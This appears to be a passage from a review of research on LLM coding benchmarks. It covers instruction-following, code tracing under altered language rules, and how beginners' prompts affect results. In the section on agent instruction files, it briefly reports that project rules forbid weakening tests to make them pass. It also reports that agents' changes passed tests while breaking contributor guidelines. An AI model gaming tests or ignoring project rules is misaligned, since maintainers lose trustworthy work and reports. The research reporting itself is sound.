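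### Familiar problems with an added condition

A teacher can also alter a well-known problem so that the usual solution no longer fits. Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi (2025), in *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems*, tested how GitHub Copilot, CodePal, and the models Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo handle this. They chose three introductory problems and nine from second- and third-year courses, mainly at KTH in Stockholm and the National Technical University of Athens. They had each tool write programs in Python, Java and C, and tested these on 1,000 random inputs per problem. Of the 36 programs for the introductory problems, 28 passed every test. For the advanced problems, only 3 of 108 did, all from Copilot.

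One of the advanced problems is to pack a list of items into as few boxes as possible, with a weight limit for each box. Copilot's program puts each item into the current box and opens a new one when the next item would exceed the limit. With a limit of 10 and items weighing 6, 5, 4 and 5, it uses three boxes, though two are enough (6 with 4, and 5 with 5). The program gave the right number of boxes on 754 of the 1,000 inputs. Catir and colleagues then told Copilot to use an algorithm that always finds the smallest number, but it again used one that doesn't.

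Other programs solved the standard problem but left out the added condition. In one exercise, the program has to bring several television channels to the same number without changing any channel twice in a row. Two programs left out the rule about consecutive changes and still gave the right answer on 96.4% of the inputs. If a benchmark had tested them on eight random inputs, about as many as a HumanEval problem has, each would have had a 75% chance of passing.

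The conditions in these examples affect the correct output, so enough tests will detect a violation. But the problem of cutting a board at the lowest cost was meant to teach dynamic programming, a method that solves small subproblems and stores their answers, and a program can pass the tests without using it. Almost all the tools tried dynamic programming and failed. The only program that passed all the tests used a simpler method that makes the lowest-cost choice available at each step, so a teacher who required dynamic programming would have to fail it.

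Catir and colleagues conclude that models tend to produce popular algorithms instead of adapting them to the task. Their examples support this, but it cannot explain all the failures, because many of the advanced programs crashed, did not compile or ran forever. Mistral Nemo also did poorly in C on two of the three introductory problems, so weak programming ability explains some of its results on the advanced problems. The study tested tools that students could easily get at the time, so its results are more relevant to teachers than to anyone interested in the limits of the technology.

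*Loop or Leap?* (2026) measures the effect of a rule more cleanly by keeping the problem the same and changing only the instruction. Its benchmark, LRLBench, has 3,000 problems from the websites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a working loop solution and a working recursive one. Requiring recursion lowered the share of fully correct programs by 7.7 to 12.1 percentage points for three models. Without any instruction, the models scored almost the same as when they had to use loops, so loops seem to be their default. The fourth and smallest model, Qwen3-4B, dropped only 0.4 points, so the drop does not simply shrink as models grow.

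Deep recursion can run out of memory on large inputs where a loop would not, so part of the drop may not reflect how well the models understand recursion. All four models are also small, with at most 31 billion parameters.

### Passing the tests and obeying the instructions

Outside courses, researchers have built benchmarks that score whether a program follows instructions separately from whether it is correct. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 810 tasks across eight programming languages, each written in both English and Chinese, with instructions about things like variable names, the number of lines or the algorithm. One piece of test code checks the program's outputs and another checks whether it follows the instructions. GPT-4.1 passed the output tests on 36.8% of the English tasks and followed the instructions on 23.0%. DeepSeek-R1 passed the output tests on 43.1%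 and followed the instructions on 18.8%.

These scores are low by design, because the annotators discarded tasks that half of a group of strong models could solve. Some may also be too low because of errors in the evaluation. In C#, every model, from the smallest to the largest, followed the instructions on between 1.9% and 6.8% of the English tasks. Models of such different ability should not score so alike, and a fault in the C# checks is a more likely cause than every model failing to follow the instructions. The English results for o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in every language, which also looks like an error. The gap appears for most models, but its size is uncertain.

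*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) used 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven instructions each. GPT-4o satisfied 92.4% of the instructions for a typical task, but satisfied all of them on only 65.6% of tasks. Much of this gap arises because missing a single instruction is enough to fail a task. A model with an independent 92.4% chance of following each of seven instructions would follow all seven 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o did better than that because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

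More than a quarter of the GPT-4o programs that followed every instruction were still incorrect. GPT-4o's programs followed every instruction and were correct on 47.9% of tasks. The reasoning model o3-mini did better, following every instruction on 84.0% of tasks and also producing a correct program on 72.0%.

*CIFE* ran no tests. It used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the programs were correct and whether they followed the instructions, which GPT-4o-mini had helped write. Some of the instructions, such as rounding the result to two decimal places, are part of the specification, and a unit test could check them. Others, such as sorting without the built-in functions, resemble a teacher's rules.

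### Models from late 2025

The models in these studies are mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several newer ones in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution*. On the Python part of *IFEvalCode*, GPT-5.2 followed every instruction on 85.7% of tasks, compared with 31.4% for GPT-4.1 in the original study's English version.

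Part of this rise comes from a change in scoring. Huang and colleagues replaced the original checks with a language model judge, and the score of the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 33.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 still scored 28 points higher under the same judge, so the improvement between models is considerable.

Huang and colleagues provide firmer evidence with their own benchmark, IFCodeBench. They made its 530 Python problems by adding instructions to exercises from three existing sets, including MBPP. Unit tests check the outputs, and syntax-tree checks like the one for `digit_sum` test whether the code follows the instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model passed the tests and the percentage on which it followed every instruction.

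| Model | Tests passed, 1–3 instructions | All obeyed, 1–3 instructions | Tests passed, 7 or more | All obeyed, 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 87.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 96.5 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 71.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 68.8 | 26.4 | 58.4 | 2.4 |

When given up to three instructions, the three strongest models followed them at least as often as they passed the tests. A typical course exercise has only one or two rules about method, so the gap between following instructions and passing tests has largely closed for these models on short Python exercises. It remains wide for small models, which a student may well run on a laptop.

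Longer lists of instructions are still a problem. With seven or more, GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 87.2% of problems and followed every instruction on 76.8%, so it did both on at least 64% and at most 76.8%. On CodeIF, a benchmark that attaches more instructions to each problem than *IFEvalCode*, it followed them all on 66.7% of tasks. Some instructions in IFCodeBench are artificial, such as a demand that variable names contain digits, and teachers and employers are unlikely to care about them. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all date from late 2025, and newer models probably do better.

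These results suggest that the lapses with higher-order functions on the McGill homework may not recur in current models. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which made those lapses, belong to an earlier generation. But OCaml is a harder case than Python, and nobody has yet repeated the hand marking with newer models.

### Rules in professional projects

Courses and industry both set rules about how a program must be written. In one example from *CIFE*, a model had to write a user registration page that stored passwords only in scrambled form. Its program ran but saved the passwords as plain text. A user testing the page would not see the problem, just as a test of `digit_sum` does not detect missing recursion.

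Software projects now write down many of their rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of these files, found that 98.2% of the sets of instructions contain at least one rule. The rules most often concern code conventions, how to build the software and how the agent should work. Some forbid weakening a test to make it pass.

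The rules serve different purposes, however. Project rules make the code easier to maintain or safer to use. A company usually wants its programmers to call the library's sorting function because it is fast and well tested, while a course forbids the same function because calling it would not show whether the student can write one. Banning loops in `digit_sum` does not improve the program, and Python programmers would normally prefer the one-line answer. Exposure to professional code could therefore even hurt a model's performance here, by making the ordinary solution its first choice.

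A course exercise states its rule next to the task, but a project's rules may be in a separate document that nobody mentions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes an agent whose change to a project passed every test but broke the project's contributor guidelines. Even when told to search for such policies, agents started a search in only 28.9% of runs. Giving them the policies in advance raised compliance by 8.75% on average, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

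*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) likewise reports that agents do not reliably follow project conventions. It also cites an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents used a tool far more often if the instruction file named it. So the instructions have an effect, but using one named tool is easier than following a whole document of conventions through a long task.

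## Does writing correct code show that a model knows what code means?

Students who can write `digit_sum` can usually also trace it, but a language model might be able to do one without the other, so researchers test the two abilities separately. To test tracing, they give the model a finished program and an input and ask it to predict the output.

### Predicting inputs and outputs

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, one of the most widely used sets of such questions, with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. They had Code Llama write many functions around common string, list and dictionary methods, then discarded any that needed heavy arithmetic or much memory and kept those that a good programmer could work out mentally in about a minute. In one task, the model gets a function and an input and predicts the output. In the other, it gets the function and the output and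 must find any input that produces it.

Here is one of the functions, slightly shortened:

```python
def f(nums):
    for i in range(-len(nums) + 1, 0):
        nums.append(nums[i])
    return nums
```

For `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, `i` takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1, and Python counts negative positions from the end of the list. The first pass appends 6, which lengthens the list, so position −3 now holds 3 instead of 1. The function returns `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 made a mistake that a student could easily make. It answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, which would be right if the list did not grow during the loop.

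GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs, and reasoning step by step before answering raised these scores to 81% and 75%. The best open models scored 44% and 47%.

Gu and colleagues also compared these scores with published HumanEval scores. Some developers had given open models further training on text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of these models, WizardCoder, was built from Code Llama 34B. It scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama, but did not do significantly better on CRUXEval. Phi-1, a very small model, beat most of the larger ones on HumanEval but came near the bottom on CRUXEval. Among models without such training, those with higher HumanEval scores tended to have higher CRUXEval scores, though the correlation was weak. So a HumanEval score gives some indication of whether a model can trace code, but a poor one if the model was trained on similar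 exercises.

### Newer models and longer programs

Models that reason before answering are now good at predicting the output of short programs. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, tested four of these models on 427 reference solutions from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Each program came with 12 inputs, some ordinary, some extreme and some invalid, such as a call with a missing argument. The models predicted the output correctly 85% to 98% of the time.

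Only some of the mistakes concerned the meaning of Python. Claude Sonnet 4 got one program wrong because it misjudged what the `split` method does to a string, which is a gap in its knowledge of the language. Other errors were miscalculations, skipped lines or misread inputs. When the researchers gave the models tools to help with the miscalculations, the models corrected 58% of them.

Meta's Code World Model learned partly from traces, step-by-step records of programs running. According to *Debugging code world models* (2026), it correctly predicts 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs and 91.4% of outputs for HumanEval programs. Strings make up 46% of the CRUXEval outputs but 73% of the ones the model gets wrong.

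Longer program runs are harder for models to trace. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, which models had to trace without tools. Each program has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a long one. For the long run, the models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

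| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In one case, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. A model that gets only the short run right probably understands the loop and makes a mistake somewhere in the 1,002 passes, as a person tracing it by hand might. But the long inputs also lead to different branches and larger values, so the length of the run may not be the only cause of the errors.

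How well models predict a program's output depends on the program's complexity as well as the length of its run. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, sorted programs into a simpler and a more complex group using nine measures, such as the depth of nesting and the number of calls to outside libraries. Ten models scored 36% lower at predicting outputs on the complex group. The programs in earlier tests of this kind, including CRUXEval, belong almost entirely to the simpler group.

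Another result also suggests that tracing and other programming skills can develop separately in models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites a Meta experiment in which adding Python traces to a small model's training raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. WizardCoder had similarly improved at writing functions without improving at tracing. However, SWE-bench Verified depends on much more than tracing, so Meta's small model may have been failing for other reasons.

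### Putting the rules in the prompt

A model might predict a program's output well because it knows Python's rules, or because it has seen many similar programs along with their results. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the rules. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language based on C, with little more than whole-number variables, arithmetic, conditions and `while` loops. The prompt contains a program and a formal list of the rules for running it.

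Each rule covers one tiny step. Take the line `x = (y + 3);` when `y` is 5. Leaving out some bookkeeping, it runs like this:

1. The lookup rule replaces `y` with its value, which gives `x = (5 + 3)`.
2. The rule for `+` replaces two numbers with their sum, which gives `x = 8`.
3. The assignment rule stores 8 in `x`.

In the first task, the model gives the final state, meaning the value of every variable at the end, which here is 8 for `x` and 5 for `y`. In the second, it lists the rules in the order in which they apply, for programs in which no variable changes before the last step. In the third, it produces the full trace, with every rule and every intermediate state.

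Thimmaiah and colleagues then altered the language in two ways. In one version, pairs of operators trade meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, and so on. Step 2 now subtracts, so `x` becomes 2, but a model that goes by habit will still answer 8. In the other version, letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. The letter that replaces `+` still means addition, so `x` is 8, but a model can't rely on its habits with `+` to get that answer.

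The team first checked that the models could read the rules by having them pick the English description of each rule from five options. Most of the 11 models did this almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of final states that six of the models got right on 162 short programs, which people had adapted from HumanEval, MBPP and similar sources.

| Model | No rules given | Normal rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
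|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 68 | 65 | 3 | 27 |

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90% under normal rules, with drops of 40 to 60 points when the rules change or the programs become more complex. The individual scores vary much more. Three of the models reached 99% or 100% under normal rules, and the drop from swapping ranged from 1 to 92 points.

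The scores are much lower on programs from a fuzzer, software that generates random but valid programs. These programs are deeply nested and have a median length of 794 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% of the final states right under normal rules, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini got 55%, 17% and 23%.

Length explains only part of the drop in Gemini's accuracy on the fuzzer's programs. The median run takes 20 steps for the short programs and 190 for the fuzzer's. If Gemini made errors at the same rate per step on both, its 99% accuracy on the short programs would fall to about 91% on the long ones (0.99 to the power of 9.5), but it scored 69%. With swapped operators, its accuracy would fall from 98% to about 83%, but it scored 39%. Gemini makes more errors per step on tangled programs, and it seems to have more trouble following an unusual rule when it also has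 many variables to track.

The full traces were the hardest task. Only four of the 11 models got any right, even on the short programs, and the best score was 35%, again from Gemini. We can learn little about habit from these scores, since Gemini scored 32% under normal rules and 35% under both alterations. One wrong entry makes the whole trace wrong, so a model that gets 95% of steps right would get about 36% of 20-step traces right.

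### Does the program run at all?

Low scores on long traces could mean that models misapply the rules, or only that they make slips when writing out long answers. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task called PrEx, which needs only a short answer. The model decides whether a program runs or breaks a rule, and names the rule if it breaks one.

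Marinov and colleagues took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each, which gave 2,946 programs including the originals. The faults are a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, division by zero, modulo by zero, and use of an undeclared variable. The prompt again contains the rules, either in the normal version, with swapped operators, or with new symbols. They tested only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These are the percentages of correct answers for the best three.

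| Model | Short, normal | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Fuzzer, normal | Fuzzer, swapped | Fuzzer, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 97 | 78 | 68 | 77 | 44 | 29 |

Random guessing would score 16% to 18%. Across all the models, the median drop on the short programs was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with new symbols.

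The fault task is less sensitive to the swap than the final-state task, so its drop of about 20 points is not directly comparable to DeepSeek-Qwen's 92-point drop on final states. Of the five faults, the swap changes only division by zero, since `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`. It leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder operator alone, and an undeclared variable is still undeclared. A model that ignored the altered rules would miss the divisions by zero but could still get the other five sixths of the programs right, or 83%. The best three models scored between 71% and 81%, so their scores are no evidence that they followed the swapped rules.

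New symbols replace every keyword, including `break` and `continue`, so the model has to look up each one. This explains why, in PrEx, new symbols hurt performance more than swapping did, although swapping had hurt more on final states. The model has never seen these symbols used as keywords, so it has no competing habit, and the 32-point drop must come from difficulty in using the rules.

Naming the wrong rule counts as a failure. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly found a remainder after division by zero but gave the number of the next rule in the list. Such cases were a small share of the mistakes on the short programs. The best models' most common mistake was declaring a faulty program valid.

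### The same logic in plain English

Models also have trouble with code for reasons unrelated to its symbols. In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the symbols by stripping meaningful names from solutions to contest problems and having o4-mini rewrite each program as English instructions, averaging 662 words. Five computer scientists checked the instructions and judged 97% of them accurate. The model under test follows the instructions for given inputs without writing or running code. To pass one of the 426 tasks in the benchmark, LogicIFEval, it must get the right outputs and the right values for counters, such as the number of times a loop ran.

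GPT-5 passed 85.0% and o3 passed 82.4%, but 15 of the 21 models passed less than 60%, and GPT-4o passed 20.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 passed 69.7% when it reasoned first and 43.9% when it answered directly.

These tasks contain no operators with changed meanings and hardly any programming notation, so the failures must come mainly from having to carry out a long procedure. Some failures on the fuzzer's programs probably have the same cause. The team also trained a small model on similar instructions, which raised its LogicIFEval score by 16.7 points and its HumanEval score by 4.6, so practice in following procedures helped it write code a little.

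### Habit or rules?

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most models rely on associations from training instead of the rules they are given. Their best evidence comes from the short programs, where DeepSeek-Qwen got 77% of the final states right when the rules used symbols it had hardly ever seen, but 3% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. The rules are equally complicated in both versions, so the natural explanation for the drop is that the model applied the operators' usual meanings.

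But the model may still know what `+` means. Someone who knows that `+` adds will find it hard to read it as minus, and may find it harder the better they know it. Suppressing a habit is a separate ability from understanding the usual rules, and the same model got 95% right under those rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues defend the swap by pointing out that operators change meaning in real programs. Python lets a programmer define a class in which `+` subtracts, and beginners learn that `2 + 3` is 5 but `"2" + "3"` is `"23"`. A symbol's meaning depends on rules that a programmer has to look up, and a model that cannot do this will misread some real code. Still, few programmers would make `+` subtract, and a program that swaps every operator with another is much stranger than anything overloading produces in practice.

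Neither study compares the models with people. Tew and Guzdial's students also did worse in unfamiliar notation, but pseudocode, unlike swapped operators, doesn't contradict anything they had learned. A careful student with a pencil and a list of swapped operators would probably make some mistakes in a 19-line program, but it is hard to believe that the student would get only 3% of such programs right. Giving a class a few dozen of the short programs would be an easy way to check.

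Habit cannot fully explain the results either. PLSemanticsBench presents the same rules in two notations, one with very small steps, which produced the scores above, and one with larger steps. With swapped operators, QwQ got 7% of the final states right in the small-step notation and 71% in the larger-step one. Its habits were the same both times, so the way the rules were written greatly affected its score. Neither notation was better for every model, as o3-mini got 63% right with small steps and 41% with larger ones.

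Not all language models have this problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely dropped on short programs. PLSemanticsBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

### Letting the model run the code

A more practical objection is that a coding agent does not need to predict what a program will do, since it can run it. In *Codoku*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) accept this and conclude that output prediction is no longer a suitable test for coding agents. An agent can find any output or intermediate value with a few tool calls, without understanding the program.

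No ready-made interpreter exists for a language with swapped operators, but an agent could write one from the rules. *Code over Words* (2026) describes a related approach for grid puzzles whose rules change. A model turns the current rules into a Python program, which an ordinary search procedure uses to choose moves. The model needed special training on pairs of puzzles with identical grids and contradictory rules. So a model's habits can also affect how it translates rules into code, though it has to get each rule right only once instead of at every step.

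Li and colleagues designed puzzles that an agent can't solve simply by running code. Each one is a program with blanks for variables, operators and constants, together with conditions that the finished program must meet. In one small example, a function returns `a + 2 * b + c` and must produce 1050 for the inputs 10 and 20, using one 500 and two zeros as the constants. Since `a` is 10 and `c` can only be 0 or −500, the solver can reason backwards that `c` is 0 and `b` is 520, so the 500 must go to `b`. Six of the 16,200 possible ways to fill the blanks work.

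Five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 300 larger puzzles as agents with every standard tool, a program that checks answers, and up to an hour per puzzle. They solved 39% to 77% of the easiest set and at most 54% of the hardest. An agent can write its own search program, so a solved puzzle doesn't prove that the model reasoned through the code itself. But the failures show that access to an interpreter doesn't make up for everything a model can't work out.

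### What this means for the syntax and semantics in a course

An introductory course tests short programs in a standard language, so the relevant scores are those for code run under the language's normal rules. The strongest models make few mistakes under these conditions. They correctly predicted at least 85% of the outputs in Abdollahi and colleagues' study, and several got nearly all the final states right in PLSemanticsBench. A teacher who saw such results from a student would conclude that the student can trace code. Courses cover more than tracing, though, and models also made mistakes on Raihan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and about variable scope in the McGill study.

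Swapped operators have little to do with an introductory course. They are closer to a later course on programming language theory, in which students apply written rules one at a time. A full trace would be a normal exam question there, though an examiner would give partial credit for a trace with one wrong entry.

PrEx is closer to what beginners do, because they regularly run into undeclared variables and division by zero. It also shows that the line between syntax and semantics depends on the language. Python reports a `break` outside a loop as a `SyntaxError` before running any code, while the grammar of the language in PrEx allows it and an execution rule rejects it.

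For smaller models, such as those students can run on their own computers, a good HumanEval score is still weak evidence that the model can trace a program. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B correctly classified only 55% of the short programs in PrEx as valid or faulty under normal rules. A student who asks such a model to explain a program may get a confident but wrong explanation.

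## What changes when beginners write the prompts and read the answers?

In a course, a beginner often writes the prompt, reads the answer and has to decide whether it is right, so a wrong explanation can do harm. HumanEval and MBPP don't measure that harm because they only check whether programs pass tests. Their prompts are also better than most beginners could write, since OpenAI researchers wrote the HumanEval prompts and the MBPP prompts had to be clear enough to code from.

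The strongest models solve nearly all simple problems with clear prompts, which leaves little to measure. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), Claude, Codex, Gemini and Grok each solved at least 99% of 200 MBPP problems once they could correct their own mistakes.

### Prompts from students with one semester of Python

Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *StudentEval* to test how models handle prompts that beginners write. Its 1,749 prompts, covering 48 problems, come from 80 students at three American institutions who had taken one semester of Python and no further computing courses. Most of the problems came from quizzes, labs and homework in introductory Python courses, so the students should have been able to solve them without a model.

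The students used a website that showed them the first line of a function and three or four tests, and they had to write the description themselves. The site sent the description and the first line to Codex, without the tests, and then tested the program that came back. Students whose program failed could rewrite the description or move on. Each student did three practice problems and then eight more.

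In a problem called `convert`, the input `[0, -1, 1, -1, 2]` should give `['A', 'B', 'C']`, because the numbers stand for letters and −1 starts a new string. One student's prompt described the steps in order and mentioned capital letters, and its pass@1 was 0.8. Another student's prompt described the same idea more briefly, without mentioning capitals, and its pass@1 was 0.

Codex had solved all 48 problems from an expert's description. From the students' first prompts, it solved 187 of 637 cases, or 29%. It solved another 185 after students rewrote their prompts, bringing the total to 58%. The students gave up on the rest. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), a related study of 120 beginners, also found that they struggled to write and edit prompts, even though software checked the results for them.

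Babe and colleagues then gave the prompts to five other models and generated 200 programs from each prompt. The table shows pass@1 in percent, with the prompts grouped by how they had done with Codex.

| Model | First prompts that failed | First prompts that worked | Last prompts that worked | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters) | 7.8 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
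| StarChat-Alpha (15.5 billion) | 10.1 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 10.9 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| Replit-Code (2.7 billion) | 3.8 | 33.6 | 18.3 | 21.1 |
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion) | 2.1 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 17.8 |

*StudentEval* separated large models from small ones more clearly than HumanEval did. StarCoderBase scored 1.7 times as high as SantaCoder on HumanEval, but 2.4 times as high on students' last successful prompts. The scores in the GPT-3.5 row are probably too low. Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% for ChatGPT on HumanEval, so the set-up here may not have suited a chat model.

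For the published version, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, after removing 74 failed prompts by students who had misunderstood the problem. Phi-1, the very small model that did well on HumanEval and badly at tracing, again did better on HumanEval than elsewhere. It scored 51% there, against 53% for the largest Code Llama, but 36% against 65% on students' last successful prompts. Babe and colleagues suggest that its textbook-style training data prepared it for prompts by experts but not for prompts by students.

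Both models scored just under 13% on the first prompts that had failed with Codex, and no other model did better. All the models did about equally badly on prompts that lacked enough information, so *StudentEval* separates models by how well they use prompts that contain enough.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and such rankings can go out of date quickly. *PyMETA* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose errors in student code, first found that a small model with special training beat larger ones that only received instructions, but newer models reversed that result. In a later run on *StudentEval*, Llama 3.1 still had difficulty with the student prompts. Current models would surely do better on the prompts that worked. On the others, they would have to guess what the student left out, because *StudentEval* does not let them ask.

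The students' results also depended on luck. Nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked with Codex had less than a 20% chance of working again with the smaller models, though for the larger ones the figure was under 3%. One prompt, about capitalising every other letter of a word, seems clear, but when Babe and colleagues ran StarCoderBase's programs for it on the same inputs, they found at least seven different behaviours. A student who gets one of the wrong programs may start changing a description that needed no changes.

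### Missing information or poor wording?

Students often blame their failures on not knowing the technical terms. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the *StudentEval* prompts to test this explanation against another, that students leave out information the model needs.

To test whether students' vocabulary made their prompts fail, researchers marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 prompts and swapped in other words that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". Two sizes of Llama 3.1 then generated 200 programs for each prompt before and after the change. Replacing an odd term with the standard one produced no reliable gains, which suggests that vocabulary was not the problem.

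Pass rates fell when "set" replaced "list", and when "print" or "display" replaced "return". These substitutions change the meaning of the prompt, because a set and a list behave differently in Python, and a function that prints its result instead of returning it fails the tests, as the learner's `capital_indexes` did.

Teachers with experience of introductory courses listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt for each problem should contain, and marked which ones appeared in 303 sequences of attempts. In one problem, `total_bill`, the inputs are a shopping list with quantities and prices, and a tax rate. A student correctly explained how to multiply quantities by prices, add up the results and apply the tax. For a bill of 14.43 with 7% tax, the program returned 15.4401, but the test expected 15.44. The student then added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and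 the next program passed.

Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time if they contained all the clues and 40% of the time if at least one was missing. Lucchetti and colleagues write that prompts with missing clues almost always fail, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% success rate. They attribute most of the successes with missing clues to function names that revealed the missing clue, prompts that simply listed the answers to the tests, and features of Python that made the clue unnecessary.

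The gap between 86% and 40% also exists partly because the team chose the clues by looking at what successful prompts tended to contain. Of the edits that led to success, 43% added no new clue. Most of these gave more detail on an existing clue, but 11% of all successful edits were trivial rewrites, which may have succeeded by chance.

The best evidence that missing information is the problem comes from students who got stuck in a loop, where editing a prompt led back to a wrong result they had already seen. These students eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for everyone else, and only 14% of the time if the loop was longer than three steps. Three quarters of the edits in these loops only reworded or adjusted existing clues, while 90% of them involved prompts with something missing.

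Lucchetti and colleagues varied the wording of prompts experimentally, but they only observed differences in the information the prompts contained. A stricter test would add or remove facts and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. *More Than a Score* (2025) does something similar by writing HumanEval prompts at several levels of detail and measuring pass@1 at each. More detail does not always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 69 contest problems on which several models did better after changes to the prompt. In one, removing a condition helped because the condition had pushed the model towards the wrong algorithm. Contest problems have long descriptions, though, so this may not apply to prompts like the beginner's for `total_bill`, which needed one more sentence.

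### Conversations instead of single prompts

Students normally talk to a chatbot over several turns. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied 2024 data from more than 900 engineering students in a C course at the University of Auckland. The students solved problems by chatting with GPT-4o mini. They saw pictures of inputs and outputs, and could run the model's code but not edit it.

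On each of the three easy problems, such as counting the negative numbers in an array, nearly all students whose first prompt failed eventually succeeded. On the three harder problems, 75%, 60% and 44% did. Students needed to solve only one of the harder problems for their marks, so some who didn't solve a problem may have just moved on.

The team checked 1,286 failed first prompts for missing information. For a problem about sorting part of an array, 93% of these prompts lacked an adequate explanation of what the function should do. For a problem about counting negatives, 94% didn't state the function's return type. But a model can usually infer that a count is a whole number. The team also did not examine the prompts that worked, which may have left out the return type just as often. The number of omissions in a first prompt had almost no relation to the number of messages the student then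 needed (correlations between −0.02 and 0.19). One student's program added up the even numbers correctly, but the student needed another message because the function had the wrong name.

Alfageeh, Kazemi Zarkouei and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompts to Propositions*, used GPT-4 to turn 1,872 student prompts into lists of requirements. They checked 234 of the lists and found 225 correct. Students whose edits mostly added requirements had shorter sessions (correlation −0.34). The average change was 0.71 requirements in failed sessions and 0.83 in successful ones, and the difference was not significant, so the results don't support the researchers' claim that students who fail change their prompts more.

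When the Auckland students described how they dealt with wrong code, they mostly mentioned clarifying the prompt or rereading the problem. They less often mentioned tracing the program, which requires the separate skill of reading code.

### Reading the reply

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested how well 32 students who had taken one introductory Python course could read generated code. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then saw a program that Code Llama had written for the same problem and predicted what it would actually return. The researchers warned them that the programs could be wrong, and half were.

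Here is one of the wrong ones, without its comments. The function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

For `["cat", "dog"]`, the right answer is `["god", "tac"]`. The program reverses the words a second time after sorting and returns `["dog", "cat"]`.

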